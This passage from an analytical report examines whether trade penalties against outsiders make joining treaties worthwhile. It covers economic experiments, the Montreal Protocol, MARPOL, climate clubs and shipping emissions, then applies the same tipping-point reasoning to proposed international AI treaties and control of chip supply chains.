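| Risk of disaster | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Players who joined | | 85% | 80% |
| Members who pledged less than they had produced at first | | 33% | 19% |
| Production choices that kept to the pledge | | 90% | 98% |

Production did not differ significantly between these treatments. Del Ponte and colleagues found the same result in versions where players rated one another for a small environmental prize. Their penalty was large enough to produce the ideal outcome if everybody joined and pledged to produce little, but nobody had to do either. The average pledge in the treatment with penalties was 26.3 units, more than players actually produced, so the penalty rarely applied.

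Members can therefore rarely or never pay a penalty either because everybody contributes, as in a linked group that everybody has joined, or because they promised so little, as in Singapore. Measuring emissions would distinguish the two cases, but counting how often members pay would not.

In a third kind of design, a penalty falls on everybody at once. Selles, Bonhommeau and colleagues (2020), in *Can the Threat of Economic Sanctions Ensure the Sustainability of International Fisheries?*, asked 51 students in Montpellier to act as states that share East Atlantic bluefin tuna. In groups of three, they chose each year's catch from a stock whose growth depended on its size. They could announce their intended catches beforehand, but the announcements were not binding.

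In one treatment there was no threat. In another, all three states paid the same fixed cost, however carefully each had fished, in every year that the stock was below a known level. The cost stood for a ban on foreign trade. In the last, players knew only that this level lay within a range 40 per cent wide. The tipping point was a quantity of fish, not a number of cooperating states. There were no outsiders, no player imposed the sanction or paid to impose it, and no player could retaliate.

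Both threats led to more careful fishing, although Selles and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Players without a threat had 2.56 times the odds of choosing the catch that maximised their immediate profit. Players were also more careful on average when they didn't know the trigger point, again contrary to the prediction, but a larger share of groups fell below it than when they knew where it was.

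Even so, only 3 of the 34 games kept the stock close to its most productive size, all of them under a threat. When players knew the trigger, the stock ended up below it in seven games and did not recover in any of them, despite the repeated cost. The threat was better for the fish but lowered average profits, because groups whose stock fell below the trigger lost so much. According to the abstract, the threat reduced the waste of economic gains, which is hard to reconcile with those profits unless the claim leaves out the sanction itself.

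### Why the linked groups did better

The table sets these experiments beside Barrett and Dannenberg's 2022 experiment. The last column compares average earnings with and without penalties.

| Experiment | Who pays the penalty | Cost to those who impose it | Can the target retaliate? | Tipping point in the number of contributors? | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022 | Outsiders | Lost trade with outsiders | Yes, automatically | Yes | Higher if nearly everyone joins |
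| Casari and Tavoni | Players who don't contribute | 1 point per target | Yes, for 1 point per target | Yes | Lower |
| Grimalda and colleagues | Any player | At least 1 token | Yes, in later rounds | No | Lower |
| Del Ponte and colleagues | Members who break their pledge | Nothing | No | No | Production unchanged |
| Selles and colleagues | Everyone | Nothing | No | No, only in the fish stock | Lower |

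Three of the four other games had no tipping point in the number of contributors, so there is no reason to expect them to reproduce Barrett and Dannenberg's results. The fourth, the Bologna club, had one. It also shared the linked game's most attractive feature, since a group in which everyone contributed paid no fines and earned the most it could. The two games differed in how groups reached full contribution and in what it cost them to fail.

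Under the multilateral rule of 2022, players who had not voted to link knew that a majority would contribute. In Bologna, however, all three players chose simultaneously in every round and joined the club for only one round at a time. Small would gain 8 points by contributing if Medium and Large were in the club, but she had to guess whether they were. The closest match in the 2022 experiment is the unilateral rule with low gains, under which players also had no assurance about one another and many groups failed to coordinate.

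Players in Bologna also lost more from disputes, relative to the gains from cooperation. In the linked game, a pair of players loses at most 6 points in a trade war, slightly more than a contribution adds to the group's total. In the Bologna club, a pair loses between 9 and 15 points when a fine is followed by retaliation, depending on their sizes, while a contribution adds 0, 6 or 12. On average, a dispute there destroyed about twice as many points as a contribution created.

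Large's indifference at the good equilibrium is a less likely explanation, because Large contributed slightly more often than Small across all five treatments (50 per cent compared with 47).

The 2022 groups could also stay in the unlinked game if their members distrusted one another, whereas the Bologna groups had to play with fines for 30 rounds. This makes the linked groups look better than an average group would under the same penalties. It also weakens Barrett and Dannenberg's evidence on surplus. Their unlinked groups earned less than the linked ones but had chosen to stay unlinked, and they ran no treatment in which groups could not link. Casari and Tavoni assigned groups at random to play with or without penalties, so their estimate of how penalties affect earnings is cleaner.

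The gain under the multilateral rule is still probably real. Even counting the groups that never linked, players under that rule earned at least about 1 point more per round than players had earned in the compulsory unlinked rounds at the start. Contributions to a public good usually fall over time, so a group that could never link would probably have earned less than players did in those opening rounds.

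## Evidence from real treaties and trade disputes

Barrett and Dannenberg compared their games to real treaties, two of which, the Montreal Protocol and MARPOL, were tipping treaties. As the theory predicts, these two won the support of nearly every country that mattered, and the Kyoto Protocol did not. But each treaty happened only once, so nobody can see how it would have done with a different penalty for outsiders.

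### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals then used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosols. According to Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, every state has since ratified it, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from non-members. They later stopped selling CFCs to non-members and importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Non-members could be exempted if they showed that they kept to the same limits, so the restrictions penalized free riding rather than failure to join.

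Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether a circuit board was cleaned with them.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trading CFCs with non-members hurt outsiders more as membership grew, because once the main producers had joined, an outsider could trade CFCs only with other outsiders. *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements*, a study of 2,097 environmental treaties, describes how several developing countries with young industries that used CFCs ratified to avoid losing this trade.

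The Protocol also could not enter into force until it had 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg think that this threshold was set with the tipping point in mind. The five players in their experiment are identical, so its threshold is a number of players. The Montreal threshold was mainly about the size of the countries, because a treaty among 11 small countries would not have threatened anyone.

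If the trade ban worked as the theory says, each new member should have made joining more attractive to the rest. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tested this using the dates on which countries ratified. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of joining rises over time, so countries would join at different dates even if they ignored one another. He estimated whether one country's ratification sped up the others' or delayed them, as it could if countries preferred to free ride once others had joined. Barrett and Dannenberg report that he found early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other countries to ratify, and that this effect was due to the trade ban.

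This is the best evidence that a tipping treaty has worked between states, but ratification dates give limited information about why governments ratified. A government that ratified soon after its neighbour may have been following it, or both may have reacted to the same news about the ozone layer. Separating these explanations depends on the model's assumptions about how the benefits change over time.

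Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, applied a similar method to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Their method allows countries to differ from one another and to leave treaties as well as join them. In their simulations, all countries join sooner if the treaty's rules make each ratification encourage the next.

### Cheap substitutes and payments

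Some countries had good reason to cut CFCs whatever others did. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be more than sixty times the cost, even if the United States acted alone. In the notation of the linked game, β was larger than α for the United States, so it did not face a prisoners' dilemma. Chemical firms then found substitutes more cheaply than many had feared, which lowered the cost for every country.

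The trade ban could still explain why countries with less to gain from protecting the ozone layer, or less money to spend on it, joined the treaty, but these countries also got time and money. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay their cuts for ten years, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay for their switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed on the fund, so the prospect of the ban alone had not brought in either country.

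Barrett thinks that payments cannot replace enforcement. He argues that they have almost no effect on how much cooperation a treaty can sustain if it relies on threats that members must be willing to carry out. In his view, payments under the Montreal Protocol mainly changed the problem from making rich countries cut their own CFCs to making them keep paying poor countries to cut theirs. On this reading, the trade ban made staying out of the treaty worse, and the fund made joining worthwhile for countries that would otherwise have lost by it.

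*Who will win the ozone game?* uses game theory to suggest that developing countries could have bargained for more money, given their strong position, and that the ten-year delay made the agreement unstable. A country could join for the trade benefits, wait ten years and then decide whether to make any cuts, though no country has left the Protocol.

Members used the design again in 2016, when they agreed in Kigali to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. The amendment bans trade with countries that don't ratify it, but the ban has its own entry-into-force threshold and starts in 2033 only if at least 70 parties have ratified by then.

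### MARPOL and Kyoto

Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater to keep steady on the return voyage, then pump it out, mixed with oil, before they loaded again. A 1954 convention limited where and how much they could discharge. Captains could ignore these limits far from shore, where nobody was watching, and only the country where a ship was registered could prosecute violations on the high seas. Governments tightened the limits several times without solving either problem.

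MARPOL, negotiated in 1973 and revised in 1978, added a requirement that new large tankers carry ballast in separate tanks that never held oil. These tanks cost money and take up cargo space, which corresponds to the extra cost in the 8-point game. But an inspector can see them in port, and a port can turn away a ship that lacks them. A tanker is worth more to its owner the more ports it can enter, so each coastal country that enforced the rule made it harder to ignore. Barrett and Dannenberg credit these network effects and coastal states' interest in keeping out dirty ships.

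Nobody seems to have estimated this effect for MARPOL as Wagner did for the Montreal Protocol, and pressure from the United States alone may explain much of the adoption of MARPOL's tanker standards. In the 1970s the United States threatened to impose its own standards if other governments did not agree on common ones. Owners who wanted to ship oil there would then have needed tankers that met the US standards, even without a treaty.

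The table compares both treaties with Kyoto.

| | Montreal Protocol | MARPOL | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifications needed | 11 states with two thirds of world consumption | 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage | 55 states, including industrialised ones with 55% of that group's emissions |
| Year of entry into force | 1989 | 1983 | 2005 |
| What an outsider loses | Trade in CFCs and products containing them | Its tankers' access to members' ports | Nothing |
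| Where members can spot a breach | At customs | In port | In national accounts, years later |

According to Barrett, Kyoto's negotiators concentrated on targets and timetables and neglected enforcement and participation. The protocol penalised only members. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. The United States never ratified and faced no penalty for staying out. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for outsiders either. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett points to the Montreal Protocol as the treaty climate negotiators should learn from.

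A trade ban might not have saved the Kyoto Protocol. Replacing CFCs affected a few industries, while cutting carbon dioxide affects nearly the whole economy, so a country saves far more by free riding on a climate treaty. Banning trade in one group of chemicals could outweigh the savings from refusing to replace CFCs. Outweighing the savings from refusing to cut carbon dioxide would take a much broader penalty, which would give outsiders more reason to retaliate.

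### Clubs that face retaliation

Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could not easily retaliate in kind against its ban on CFC trade with them, because they gained nothing by refusing a trade that members had already stopped. Governments have also rarely challenged such treaties in court. The United States, for example, is outside the Basel Convention, which restricts members' trade in hazardous waste with non-members. According to *Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements*, it has never brought a WTO case against that treaty or any other environmental treaty that discriminates against non-members, although it brings more WTO cases than almost any other country.

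A tariff on everything an outsider sells would be different, because the outsider could retaliate. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, Hagen and Schneider summarise their 2021 study of climate clubs whose targets do so. Sanctions then help only if the club is already large enough when it introduces them, and otherwise they can reduce cooperation. Even when the club grows, the damage to trade can be considerable. The linked game also requires a large club when targets retaliate, since its tipping point is then always above half of the other countries.

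Hagen and Schneider also find that sanctions work only if both Europe and the United States belong to the club. Joint membership looks unlikely for now, as the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026.

Size is only part of what a club needs. Rowan (2024), in *Effective climate clubs require ambition, leverage and insulation*, argues that its members must have three things:

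- **Ambition:** they want strong climate policy themselves.
- **Leverage:** the countries that lag behind depend on trade with them, so exclusion hurts.
- **Insulation:** they can withstand retaliation from those countries.

Rowan built a model of 150 states and compared it with data on trade and emissions. He found that a country that helps the club in one way may weaken it in another. For example, a country that trades heavily with laggards has leverage over them, but it also has more to lose if they retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg's countries are identical, so they never face this conflict.

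### A climate club played by experts

In July 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a one-day game about a climate club. *Power and Planet* reports how 25 specialists in climate and trade played governments over the years 2027 to 2032. One team represented the G7 countries except Italy, together with Australia and South Korea. Another represented China, and a third represented nine emerging economies. The organisers told the first team to form the club. After that, players could set any trade, economic and climate policies they liked.

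The club exempted its members from one another's carbon border charges and let each set its own charge on outsiders. Mexico and Turkey, which had strong trade ties to existing members, joined after winning special terms. Mexico later left because of inflation and shrinking opportunities inside the club. India, Brazil and Indonesia, which emit far more than Turkey, stayed out, and nobody directly invited India. China first complained, then backed a WTO case, and in the last round banned exports of technology for processing critical minerals. China's players kept their retaliation narrow because they thought the country's economy could not sustain a large trade war.

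The organisers scored each team's position. After the first round, the club had raised its founders' score for emissions from 2 to 4 but lowered their scores for the economy and for political support at home by 2 each. By the end, trade tensions had grown and climate ambition had risen only modestly.

This was one run of a game in which the organisers decided the scores and tossed a coin over whether the WTO's appeal body would return to work. The club also wasn't a tipping treaty. It had no entry-into-force threshold, and its founders argued for so long that outsiders had to wait for the terms. The game does suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg were right to expect outsiders to retaliate, although cautious players took years of game time to do it.

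Access to the club's free market for green goods drew countries in, while offers of technology and investment did little. The study of 2,097 environmental treaties points the same way. It used data from 1945 to 2015 to compare trade between members with trade between members and outsiders. Clauses that opened up trade favoured members over outsiders, but clauses that restricted trade did not. By this measure, almost a quarter of the treaties work as clubs, whether or not their negotiators intended it.

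This casts some doubt on treaties that rely on punishment. But the study did not test whether the advantage persuaded anyone to join, and about two thirds of the treaties it covered have only two parties. Privileges for members also give a club little leverage when most tariffs are already low.

### Europe's carbon border charge

No climate club has yet imposed a tariff on outsiders. In *Climate club politics*, Unger (2026) reviewed 136 publications and found that most dealt with hypothetical clubs. Existing clubs mainly share knowledge and raise awareness. For example, most members of an alliance to phase out coal power had no coal power when they joined or had almost phased it out, like the players in Singapore who pledged what they would have done anyway. The G7's Climate Club has grown to 46 members.

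The closest thing in force to a climate penalty is the European Union's carbon border charge, which Unger classes as a domestic measure rather than a club. It applies to imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers had to report the emissions from making these goods. Since 1 January 2026, they have also had to pay for those emissions, at a rate tied to the price European producers pay for emission permits. The EU will phase in the charge until 2034, as it stops giving its own producers free permits.

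Importers can subtract any carbon price paid in the country of origin from the EU's carbon border charge. Suppose the price is €80 a tonne, and a country's steelmakers sell the EU a million tonnes of steel a year, emitting 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. Once the charge is fully phased in, importers would pay the EU €160 million a year. If the country taxed those emissions at the same rate, it would collect the €160 million instead, and its steel would cost European buyers no more than under the EU charge.

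The EU's carbon border charge gives governments a reason to price carbon even if no other country does, so it needs no tipping point. The incentive is narrow, because a country can respond by taxing only what it sells to Europe, and the charge gives it no reason to tax power stations that serve its own cities. The pressure would grow if other large importers brought in similar charges, and Britain has announced one for January 2027. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading scheme, and its government had long cited the border charge as a reason for one.

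Other countries have resisted the EU's carbon border charge, but so far this has not led to a tariff war. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025, and India has objected repeatedly. In August 2025 the European Commission promised the United States more flexibility in applying the charge, as part of a wider trade deal that Washington had pressed for with its own tariffs. The charge stayed in place, but a large trading partner was able to bargain over it.

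### The shipping vote of October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees MARPOL, came close to adopting a global price on shipping emissions in 2025. Its net-zero framework would amend MARPOL so that ships above 5,000 gross tonnes pay if the greenhouse gas emissions from their fuel exceed a limit that falls each year. In principle, this had all the advantages of the old tanker rule. Ports can check ships, and shipowners can't escape the rule by changing flag if the ports they need to use apply it. Amendments to MARPOL take effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object.

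In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16. The United States had walked out of the talks and warned that it would respond if the charge went ahead. A week before the final vote in October, it said it was considering measures against countries that supported the framework, including port fees, visa restrictions for crews, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials. On 17 October the committee voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to postpone the decision for a year.

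In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game, outsiders can retaliate only once there is an agreement, but the United States threatened countries over the vote itself. These threats removed the protection that an entry-into-force threshold is supposed to give the first countries to sign. A small shipping nation that voted yes would risk American penalties even if the framework failed, and its single vote would hardly change the result.

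The United States was probably not the only reason for the adjournment. Saudi Arabia, which proposed it, opposed the framework as an oil exporter, and some governments had doubts about the cost. The votes alone can't show how many governments changed sides out of fear. But the episode reverses what happened in the 1970s, when American pressure helped to push the tanker standard through. A country that controls enough trade can move the other countries in a treaty towards either equilibrium.

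### How far student games predict governments

Governments differ in more than size from students playing for a few euros. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 sources in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?* and found that 92 of the studies used only students, while just 21 drew on people such as climate policy-makers or workers in affected industries.

The review lists seven ways in which these games depart from climate policy. Three bear directly on tipping treaties:

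- **Starting point:** Players usually begin with no history of cooperation, and only 17 studies let them communicate.
- **Payoffs:** Players can see exactly how their choices affect everyone's earnings, while people in the real world are often unaware of what their emissions do.
- **Contributions:** Everyone contributes in the same way, by giving or not taking tokens, whereas governments do very different things and may fail to recognise one another's efforts.

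The first of these differences probably leads experiments to understate how well governments can coordinate. Diplomats talk for years before they sign a treaty, and a group trying to get past a tipping point needs the assurance that such talks can give. The 2022 groups did have some history from their five compulsory rounds. The other two differences lead experiments to overstate coordination, because governments can disagree about whether joining is worthwhile and whether the others are doing their part. Martin and colleagues recommend asking whether a game has the same basic incentives and information as the policy problem. They think that games in which a group must reach a target to avoid a catastrophe suit treaty negotiations well.

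A more direct check is whether people who cooperate in a game also cooperate outside it. Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, had the same people play a public goods game and decide how much money to give towards real cuts in carbon dioxide. In the standard game, the two choices were uncorrelated among both students and members of the public. When the researchers made the game more like climate change, with larger groups, lower returns to each player and unequal gains, the correlation became sizable, especially among students. Members of the public gave more than students in both tasks, so student experiments probably overstate how selfish people are.

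That result is evidence against predicting climate policy from how generous students are in a prisoners' dilemma. It matters less for the tipping experiments, which depend on people following their own interest once enough others have joined. A government can do that without being generous, but it has to expect enough others to join, and Goeschl and colleagues' study doesn't test whether students and governments form such expectations in the same way.

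Although the CSIS players were specialists, they spent considerable time clearing up misunderstandings about the terms after the teams published their proposals. They had goals and scores but no table of payoffs, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's students could see what joining would earn them before they voted.

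## Would trade penalties make joining an AI treaty worthwhile?

Nobody has a payoff table for an AI treaty, and there is no precedent to measure. The only binding international treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention, doesn't restrict trade with outsiders. But the linked game shows which quantities matter. When outsiders retaliate, a tipping point exists only if (b − c)(N − 1) is larger than α − β. For an AI treaty, α − β is what a country gains by ignoring the rules, and b − c is how much more it earns from free trade with a partner than from a trade war with that partner.

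### Three penalties for outsiders

Members of an AI treaty could penalise outsiders in three ways:

- **Chip denial:** members refuse to sell outsiders advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them.
- **Chip boycott:** members refuse to buy outsiders' AI chips.
- **AI import ban:** members refuse services that run on outsiders' AI models, and goods that outsiders made with them.

A chip boycott or an AI import ban works like the tariffs in the linked game. Each new member closes another market to outsiders, so they lose more as the treaty grows. Chipmakers would lose heavily, because designing a chip and building a factory costs about the same however many chips they sell.

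A treaty's ability to deny chips to outsiders depends on which countries join. If every country with a major role in making advanced chips is a member, outsiders can't buy them whether the treaty has 10 members or 100, because the other 90 have none to sell. But even 100 members may not be able to deny outsiders much if a major supplier stays out.

One country's trade penalties can sometimes be enough to make foreign companies comply with its rules. Foreign chip companies follow American export rules even though no law of their own country obliges them to, according to an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law. A company that breaks the rules may be put on the Entity List, a US blacklist that bars Americans from doing business with it, and few global technology companies could survive that.

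A government can also deny outsiders AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the United States required the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The United States needed no allies to cut off foreign users. They got the more widely used model back on 1 July 2026, with tighter guardrails.

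These measures show how much a supplier can withhold, but they were not treaty penalties. A penalty gives a country a reason to join a treaty only if joining ends the penalty, and no country could regain access to the chips or models by regulating AI more strictly.

The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the closest thing to a conditional offer. It allowed each country in a large middle tier about 50,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip) from 2025 to 2027 before stricter licensing applied. That many chips would have cost roughly $1.6 billion at 2025 prices. Governments could double their allowance by aligning their export controls and security rules with American ones. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before the caps took effect, so we don't know how many governments would have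 accepted the offer.

### What the proposals would do to outsiders

The idea of enforcing AI standards through trade goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 plan for an international body that certifies countries. The plan is modelled on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering, which set standards for countries and leave governments to regulate companies. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the scheme, and that their bans on imports and exports would give others a reason to join.

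In the weaker version of the plan, each certified country decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified ones. In the stronger version, after some lead time, a country must write the restrictions into its own law to be certified. Members would then have to act together to stop penalising outsiders, whereas normally they have to act together to start. The stronger version resembles the linked game, in which contributing and penalising outsiders were a single choice.

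*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that fail to meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Unlike under American chip controls, a country could regain access by complying.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. Countries that joined would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would also put every cluster with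 more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under international monitoring.

The draft treats members and outsiders very differently:

- Members could normally sell one another AI chips, as long as the treaty's technical body tracked them.
- Sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders would carry a presumption of denial.
- Members would need authorisation to sell outsiders even ordinary chips made on a 28-nanometre process or anything finer.

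Selling chipmaking machines to another member would need the agreement of the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, because a factory keeps producing chips long after today's chips are obsolete. Scher and colleagues see the right to make and own AI chips as a positive incentive to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but members could also cut off their access to those chips and to AI models.

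The draft treaty's penalties go beyond trade. If a country inside or outside the treaty tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. A payoff table for this treaty would have to include the threat of attack, which was absent from all the experiments.

Under the MIRI draft, a member that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country that joins therefore puts the chips it already owns at risk, which makes joining less attractive to a government that isn't sure it will want to stay. In the 2022 experiment, by contrast, a player who left the agreement was no worse off than one who had never joined.

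Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training that the NATO countries and China have signed and weaker AI powers have not. Finke focuses on when members should relax the cap, and expects them to press the others to sign. Finke also says that a good reputation is worth most to a country if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, which Finke considers uncertain. If AI let a country make for itself much of what it now imports, b − c would shrink and every trade penalty would weaken.

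### What staying out is worth

The penalty a treaty needs depends on how much its members must give up. The 2023 plan would set minimum standards for frontier AI (general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety). Most countries have no company that builds such models, so they would give up little by adopting the standards, and the international body could do the monitoring for those that want it. For these countries α − β may be close to zero, in which case a small penalty would be enough. Countries with frontier companies, whose signatures matter most, would give up more.

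The MIRI draft would require a halt that could last decades. Scher and colleagues accept that this would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A country that stayed out would avoid those costs and might overtake the members.

A government's gain from staying out also depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. If it expected its own superintelligence to kill its citizens, it would not build one whatever other countries did, so there would be no prisoners' dilemma and no need for a penalty. The United States similarly had reason to cut CFCs on its own. Scher and colleagues hope that leaders will come to see superintelligence this way, but they concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025. Trade penalties are most useful for governments that see a shared danger but would rather leave the sacrifices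 needed to avoid it to others.

### How substitutes move the tipping point

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when outsiders find substitutes for what members withhold. Suppose there are 21 identical countries, so each has 20 others to consider. As in the experiments, a country gains 3 points by staying out. Free trade in AI products with one partner is worth 0.8 points more than a trade war with that partner. The tipping-point formula gives

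k = 20/2 + 3/(2 × 0.8) ≈ 11.9,

so joining pays once 12 others have joined.

The table's middle column shows the results if both sides of each trade war find substitutes that offset part of the 0.8 points, and the right-hand column shows the results if only outsiders do.

| Share of the loss that substitutes make up | Others who must join, if both sides find substitutes | Others who must join, if only outsiders do |
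|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 12 |
| 20% | 13 | 14 |
| 40% | 14 | 15 |
| 60% | 15 | 17 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The tipping point disappears when substitutes offset about 81 per cent of the loss. The last country outside then loses less than 3 points in total from 20 trade wars, so it stays out. The penalty weakens faster as substitution rises. In the middle column of the table, the first 60 percentage points of substitution raise the number of countries required by three, and the next 20 raise it by five. The numbers in the right-hand column are higher because early members still lose the full 0.8 points on each outsider, while outsiders lose less.

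The formula assumes that staying out is worth 3 points no matter how many others join. This may be wrong for AI, because a country that keeps developing AI while everyone else has stopped could gain a lot. If each additional member added 0.2 points to the gain from staying out, 14 others would have to join instead of 12. If each added 0.65 points or more, there would be no tipping point.

Chip denial needs a separate term because the penalty doesn't grow with each new member. Suppose advanced chips are worth 5 points to every country and the suppliers have already joined. If members use no other penalty, a country that joins gains 5 points' worth of chips and gives up 3 points, so it joins however many others have, and there is no tipping point. But if substitutes make up 40 per cent of the chips' value, the gain from joining falls to 3 points and joining no longer pays for anyone. Among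 identical countries, chip denial alone therefore brings in either all of them or none, depending on how good the substitutes are.

Members could combine chip denial with the trade penalties in the table. If outsiders have no substitutes for the chips, the tipping point is 10 + (3 − 5)/(2 × 0.8), or 8.75, so joining is worthwhile once 9 others have joined. That is fewer than half of the 20, and tariffs alone can never bring the tipping point below half if outsiders retaliate. Control over something outsiders badly need could therefore make joining the safer choice. How far this applies to real countries depends on how strong that control is.

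### The case for strong leverage

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe the supply chain:

- Nvidia, an American company, designs the vast majority of AI chips.
- TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three factories can run the process used for most AI chips.
- ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.
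- Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Four governments could therefore impose most of the restrictions. The United States also has ways to pressure the others. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Trump administration's AI plan proposes secondary tariffs and rules that cover products made abroad, to keep allies from selling what the United States restricts.

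Scher and colleagues also estimate that an AI chip has a useful life of a few years, so a country that had stocked up before a treaty would still fall behind once it could buy no more. Small clusters would be little help at first, since they estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit on training.

Nearly every country lacks all four parts of this supply chain. For Brazil or Turkey, the only likely substitute would be Chinese chips.

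### The case that leverage is wasting

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that access to older lithography machines has let Chinese chipmakers expand much faster than American officials expected. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, has already sold chips that compete with those at the American-led frontier. It is also developing a five-nanometre process. The process would cost much more than TSMC's equivalent but would give Huawei, which designs AI chips, a supply that sanctions could not cut off.

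The Asia Society attributes part of this growth to the restrictions, arguing that they sped up Chinese investment and workarounds and may be eroding American companies' sales and research budgets. If AEI is right, closing the loophole would preserve the leverage for longer, but if the Asia Society is right, tightening the controls could use it up sooner. They could both be right, with tighter controls slowing Chinese production now while giving China more reason to build its own industry. Either way, a treaty that starts later will face outsiders with more substitutes.

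The United States has also been letting companies sell China chips that it could withhold as a penalty. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and that AMD could sell its MI325X. An export rule followed, along with a semiconductor tariff that has broad exceptions for chips used in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. These sales add to the stock of chips that China would keep if a treaty later cut it off. The counter-argument is that customers who rely on Nvidia have more to lose from a cutoff than customers who have already moved to Huawei, so selling some chips may keep the threat effective.

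Threatening to deny China chips has little force, because its government is already turning foreign chips away. In July 2025 its regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and then discouraged companies from buying it. Later that year they reportedly told data centres with state funding to use domestic chips. The US Commerce Department took a step towards an American boycott in May 2025, when it warned that companies using certain Huawei AI chips risked breaking US export rules.

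Even a complete ban on sales would leak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls depend on abilities they don't provide: checking what buyers do with chips after a sale, spotting chips that reach a banned country through a third one, and stopping banned users from renting chips online or pooling weaker ones. Here the number of members does matter a little, because each country that joins and tracks its chips closes a possible smuggling route.

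Progress in software makes every leak of chips more serious. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 16 H100s two years of training today would take them about 27 days in three years. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research. A treaty that denied chips but let research continue would have to stop ever smaller numbers of chips from getting through.

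### Refusing outsiders' AI

An AI import ban doesn't depend on who makes chips, so it could outlast control over the chip supply chain. But a car or program designed with help from an uncertified model would be at least as hard to recognise at a border as the circuit boards that the Montreal Protocol's members decided not to ban. A ban on goods whose supply chains involve uncertified AI would have to rely on paperwork or cover everything a non-member sells.

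Services are easier to block, and the European Union already has the power to do so. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine developers and, if necessary, order them to restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

This power applies to companies wherever they are based. A developer in a country with no AI law can keep selling in the EU if it complies, and one in a country with strict laws can still break the EU's rules. Like Europe's carbon border charge, this power gives companies a reason to meet European standards in what they sell to Europe but gives their governments little reason to join a treaty. The EU could change that by making market access depend on the home country's rules, but other countries would probably retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on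 countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory against American companies.

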